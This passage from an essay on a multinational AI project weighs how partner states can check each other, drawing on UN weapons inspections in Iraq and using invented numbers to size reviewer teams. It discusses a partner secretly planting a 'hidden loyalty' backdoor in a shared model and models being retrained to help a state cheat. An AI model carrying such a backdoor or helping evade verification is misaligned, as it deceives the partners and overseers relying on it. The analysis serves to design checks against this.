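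Iraq expelled six Americans on 13 November. Butler then withdrew everyone except a skeleton staff, saying, "We will not accept this illegal separation of nationalities" (Los Angeles Times, *Baghdad Expels Americans; U.N. Team Pulls Out*). The Security Council condemned the expulsions (United Nations, 1997).

UNSCOM would have kept most of its expertise in Baghdad if inspectors from other countries had continued, but a state that may exclude one nationality can exclude the inspectors it fears most. To guard against this, a joint AI project could let partner A's security office reject a particular reviewer from partner B if it gave a reason, and B would then send someone else.

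Whether a nationality split stops partners from checking one another also depends on which things it puts off limits. Allied sailors on NATO's planned fleet could have noticed a stolen missile but not a secret switch in a warhead, and Britain can test the F-35 without reading all its software. The US order of June 2026 went much further, because it cut foreigners off from the models themselves.

In a joint AI project, B could check its partner almost as well without access to the methods that make training efficient, but much less well without the data and code for the last stages of training. A state that planned to cheat would want to restrict access to that data and code, and could truthfully say that they contained valuable secrets.

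Before partners agree to close a compartment, they should ask what breaches it could hide. They also need to see the list of people in it. A need-to-know compartment doesn't restrict access by nationality, but if one partner happens to staff it entirely with its own citizens, it hides just as much from the other partners as a nationality split would.

### What outsiders can discover

The third premise, that nothing else reveals cheating, is false as a general claim. Iraq concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995, although UNSCOM inspectors had been in the country since 1991. Their evidence eventually pressured Iraq into revealing parts of it. Records from companies that had sold Iraq equipment were an important source, because inspectors could compare them with Iraq's declarations. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who headed Iraq's military industries, also defected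 to Jordan in 1995 and gave interviews to inspectors.

So outsiders found a secret programme without working inside it, but it took them four years, in which an AI project could train several generations of models.

Some breaches would be quicker to find. On the space station, NASA could measure the loss of air from the Russian tunnel whether or not Roscosmos explained it. A large training run also leaves evidence outside the team running it, such as chip use, power consumption and hardware purchases. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking the chips, because few companies make them and a secret data centre could be hard to spot.

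A's own citizens could also reveal a breach, and under a nationality split they would be the only witnesses inside. The hidden antennas became public because US government employees talked to a reporter, three years after UNSCOM's relays came into use. Those employees might have talked sooner if they'd had a safe way to do it, but most citizens will hesitate to report their own government to a foreign one.

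AI systems might eventually provide a check on the partners too. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to help violate an international agreement. If A relied on AI for much of its engineering, it might then struggle to cheat without the models' help. They think a few years of substantial work could probably make the systems of 2024 follow such principles, but that this might be extremely difficult for much more capable systems. A could also retrain its own copies to help it cheat.

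The argument that nationality splits stop partners from checking one another is strongest for hidden loyalties, which are hard to find by questioning a model. If partner A closed both the weights and the late stages of training to partner B's staff, B would have to hope that someone from A reported any hidden loyalty.

### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how many partner reviewers a compartment might need. Its numbers are invented, and only the way they combine matters.

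Suppose 18 engineers from A work on the late stages of training, and A is considering adding a hidden loyalty to the model. Each reviewer from a partner state who works alongside them has a 0.2 chance of spotting it, independent of the other reviewers. One reviewer has a 0.8 chance of missing it, and two have a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of both missing it, so the chance that at least one of the two spots it is 0.36.

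If A cheats without being caught, it gains 1. If its partners catch it, it loses 2, perhaps because they withdraw their money and engineers. When the chance of being caught is d, A's expected gain from cheating is (1 − d) × 1 − d × 2, or 1 − 3d. This is negative if d is more than one third, so A then does better by keeping its promise.

| Partner reviewers | Chance that someone spots the breach | What A can expect from cheating |
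|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.49 | −0.46 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −1.02 |

Letting more people into the compartment also raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each person who knows the recipe has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent. If the project opened the recipe to 100 people, the chance would be about 63 per cent.

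Two reviewers can do their job in a small compartment without adding much risk of a leak. With only A's 18 engineers inside, the chance of a leak in a year is 17 per cent. Adding the reviewers raises it to 18 per cent and makes cheating no longer worthwhile for A. Opening the recipe to everyone would deter cheating equally well, but with a much higher risk of a leak.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each reviewer had only a 0.1 chance of spotting the breach, the partners would need four of them. Nobody has measured the true chance, which would depend on how skilled the reviewers were and how carefully A hid the loyalty.

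The gain from cheating matters even more. Detection deters A when d exceeds the gain divided by the gain plus the loss. If successful cheating were worth 5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from one third to five sevenths, or about 0.71, and the partners would need six reviewers. An irreversible lead in AI might be worth so much that no realistic number of reviewers would deter A. The partners would then need to make cheating impossible, for example by controlling the chips jointly, because they might not be able to punish it afterwards.

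### When two reviewers count as one

The calculation assumed that the reviewers work independently. Suppose instead that they use the same checklist and the second tends to agree with the first. If the second reviewer adds nothing in a fraction c of cases, the detection chance is 0.36 − 0.16c. When c is one sixth, the chance falls to one third and the deterrent is gone.

Collusion has the same effect. A might offer C cheap access to computing if C's reviewer kept quiet. Only B's reviewer would then be looking, with a 0.2 chance of catching A, and A could expect to gain 0.4 by cheating.

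With two reviewers each from B and C, the chance of detection would be 0.59. If either government told its reviewers to keep quiet, the other government's two would still have a 0.36 chance of detection, which is just enough. The chance of a leak would rise from 18 to 20 per cent.

Reviewers from the same government are unlikely to be fully independent. The UN chose the commissioners on UNSCOM's advisory board as individuals, not as representatives of their countries, but most of them echoed their governments' political views, according to UNMOVIC. Two reviewers from B might likewise overlook whatever B's government did not want to hear about.

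Keeping the reviewers apart until they had reported, as CERN did with its two Higgs experiments, would make them more independent. They would still share some blind spots if they had all trained at the same few universities.

### Mixed compartments, inspections and rotation

The partners have at least three ways to keep some secrecy without losing their ability to check one another. They could put people from every partner inside each sensitive compartment, inspect on demand, or rotate their reviewers.

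The first approach limits access by need to know rather than nationality, and treats reviewing as a job that every partner is entitled to fill. There is some precedent for limiting access this way in a multinational body. The plan for UNMOVIC restricted details such as the sites and timing of inspections to those who needed them, whatever their country. At wartime Los Alamos, British scientists headed several joint groups, although the plutonium groups remained closed to them.

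A mix of nationalities also makes findings more credible. UNMOVIC found that with inspectors from so many countries, Iraq could not accuse every team of having a hidden agenda. If reviewers from partners B and C both reported a hidden loyalty, A would find it harder to dismiss it as B's politics.

The drawback is that compartments grow as more states join. MacAskill's plan has nine founding states. If A were one of them and each of the other eight placed one reviewer beside A's 18 engineers, the chance of a leak would be 23 per cent a year. With two reviewers from each state, it would be 29 per cent. Large partnerships might have to let groups of allies share reviewers, which would work only among governments that trusted one another to pass on bad news.

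Inspection on demand exposes much less, because B's inspector would arrive at short notice, look at what she had come to see, and leave. UN inspectors in Iraq relied heavily on this method. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between November 2002 and March 2003, and according to its founding plan, inspections become decisively more effective as warning times shorten.

On-demand inspection suits buildings and chips better than files. A missile is hard to move in the hour before an inspector arrives, but A could delete training data in seconds. Inspecting software on demand would work only if the project had kept logs and copies under joint control from the start. The inspector would also face the problem the 1946 board described, because she would be looking for tricks in a system she did not work on.

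Inspection rights can also lead to disputes about their limits. UNSCOM's mandate let it go anywhere at any time but also required it to respect Iraq's sovereignty, and Iraq disputed its access to military sites and presidential palaces for years. UNMOVIC concluded that a mandate should be as specific as possible. The partners in an AI project would do well to list the rooms and logs that each may inspect and how much notice each must give.

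Rotation changes who does the reviewing. A reviewer who has worked beside A's engineers for five years may have become their friend, or stopped noticing things a newcomer would find strange. Regular rotation would also make it harder for A to rely on a secret arrangement with one reviewer.

But reviewers who leave take their knowledge with them. Suppose each person who knows the recipe has the same invented 1 per cent chance of leaking it each year. If two reviewers stayed for five years, the chance that either leaked it would be about 10 per cent. If the project replaced both every year and former reviewers remained just as likely to leak, ten people would know the recipe by the fifth year, and the chance would be 26 per cent.

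Rotation also reduces expertise. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspectors back for follow-up visits, and their replacements spent much of their time learning about the sites and people. UNMOVIC planned to rotate staff between fieldwork and analysis, but the plan failed because both needed the same few experienced people. An AI project could replace one reviewer at a time, every few years, so that each newcomer learned from someone who knew the work.

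A mixed compartment with slow rotation is probably the best choice for the late stages of training, which a visiting inspector would understand least. Inspection on demand is better for counting chips and checking A's other data centres, where the partners would not want to keep staff permanently.

### The reviewer as the likeliest leak

A might reply that B's reviewers are more likely to leak than A's own engineers, because B's government would welcome the recipe and the reviewers may have colleagues at home who are building a competing model. If two reviewers each had a 10 per cent chance of leaking in a year instead of 1 per cent, the chance of a leak from the 20-person compartment that year would be 32 per cent. If B ordered its reviewers to report everything they learned, a leak would be certain.

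The UNSCOM case gives A some support. If Gellman's sources were right, a government lent technical staff to an international body and used them for its own spying on the country under inspection, which is close to what A would fear from B.

Oppenheimer and the other consultants acknowledged in 1946 that passing on any part of America's knowledge could speed up a rival's effort to make atomic weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts that international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner, because the agency in charge would need that knowledge. The consultants thought this acceptable because the monopoly would disappear anyway. A state that leads in AI might accept the same reasoning if it expected its lead to be short, and reject it if it hoped to stay ahead for good.

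Choosing reviewers from countries with no AI project of their own would reduce the danger, but they may not have enough expertise. UNMOVIC found that few people had practical experience of mass-producing chemical and biological agents, and that those people came from very few states. Similarly, the reviewers most likely to recognise a trick in A's training code would often come from the countries best able to use it.

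The project could also employ the reviewers itself, as the UN did after 1999, and forbid them to take instructions from home. This would reassure A, but it would weaken the check for B, because B's reviewers could no longer tell their government what they had seen. As a compromise, reviewers could send home only warnings of a breach, which would go to every partner at once. B's experts might need to see the suspicious code before they could judge a warning, so the rules would also have to specify who could release it and how quickly.

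A has less to fear from an ally's reviewer than from a rival's, and could reasonably let a rival's reviewer see only the training data and the weights. If A refused to share even those, B would have no reliable way to check the shared model for a hidden loyalty, and should not use it for anything B could not safely let A control.
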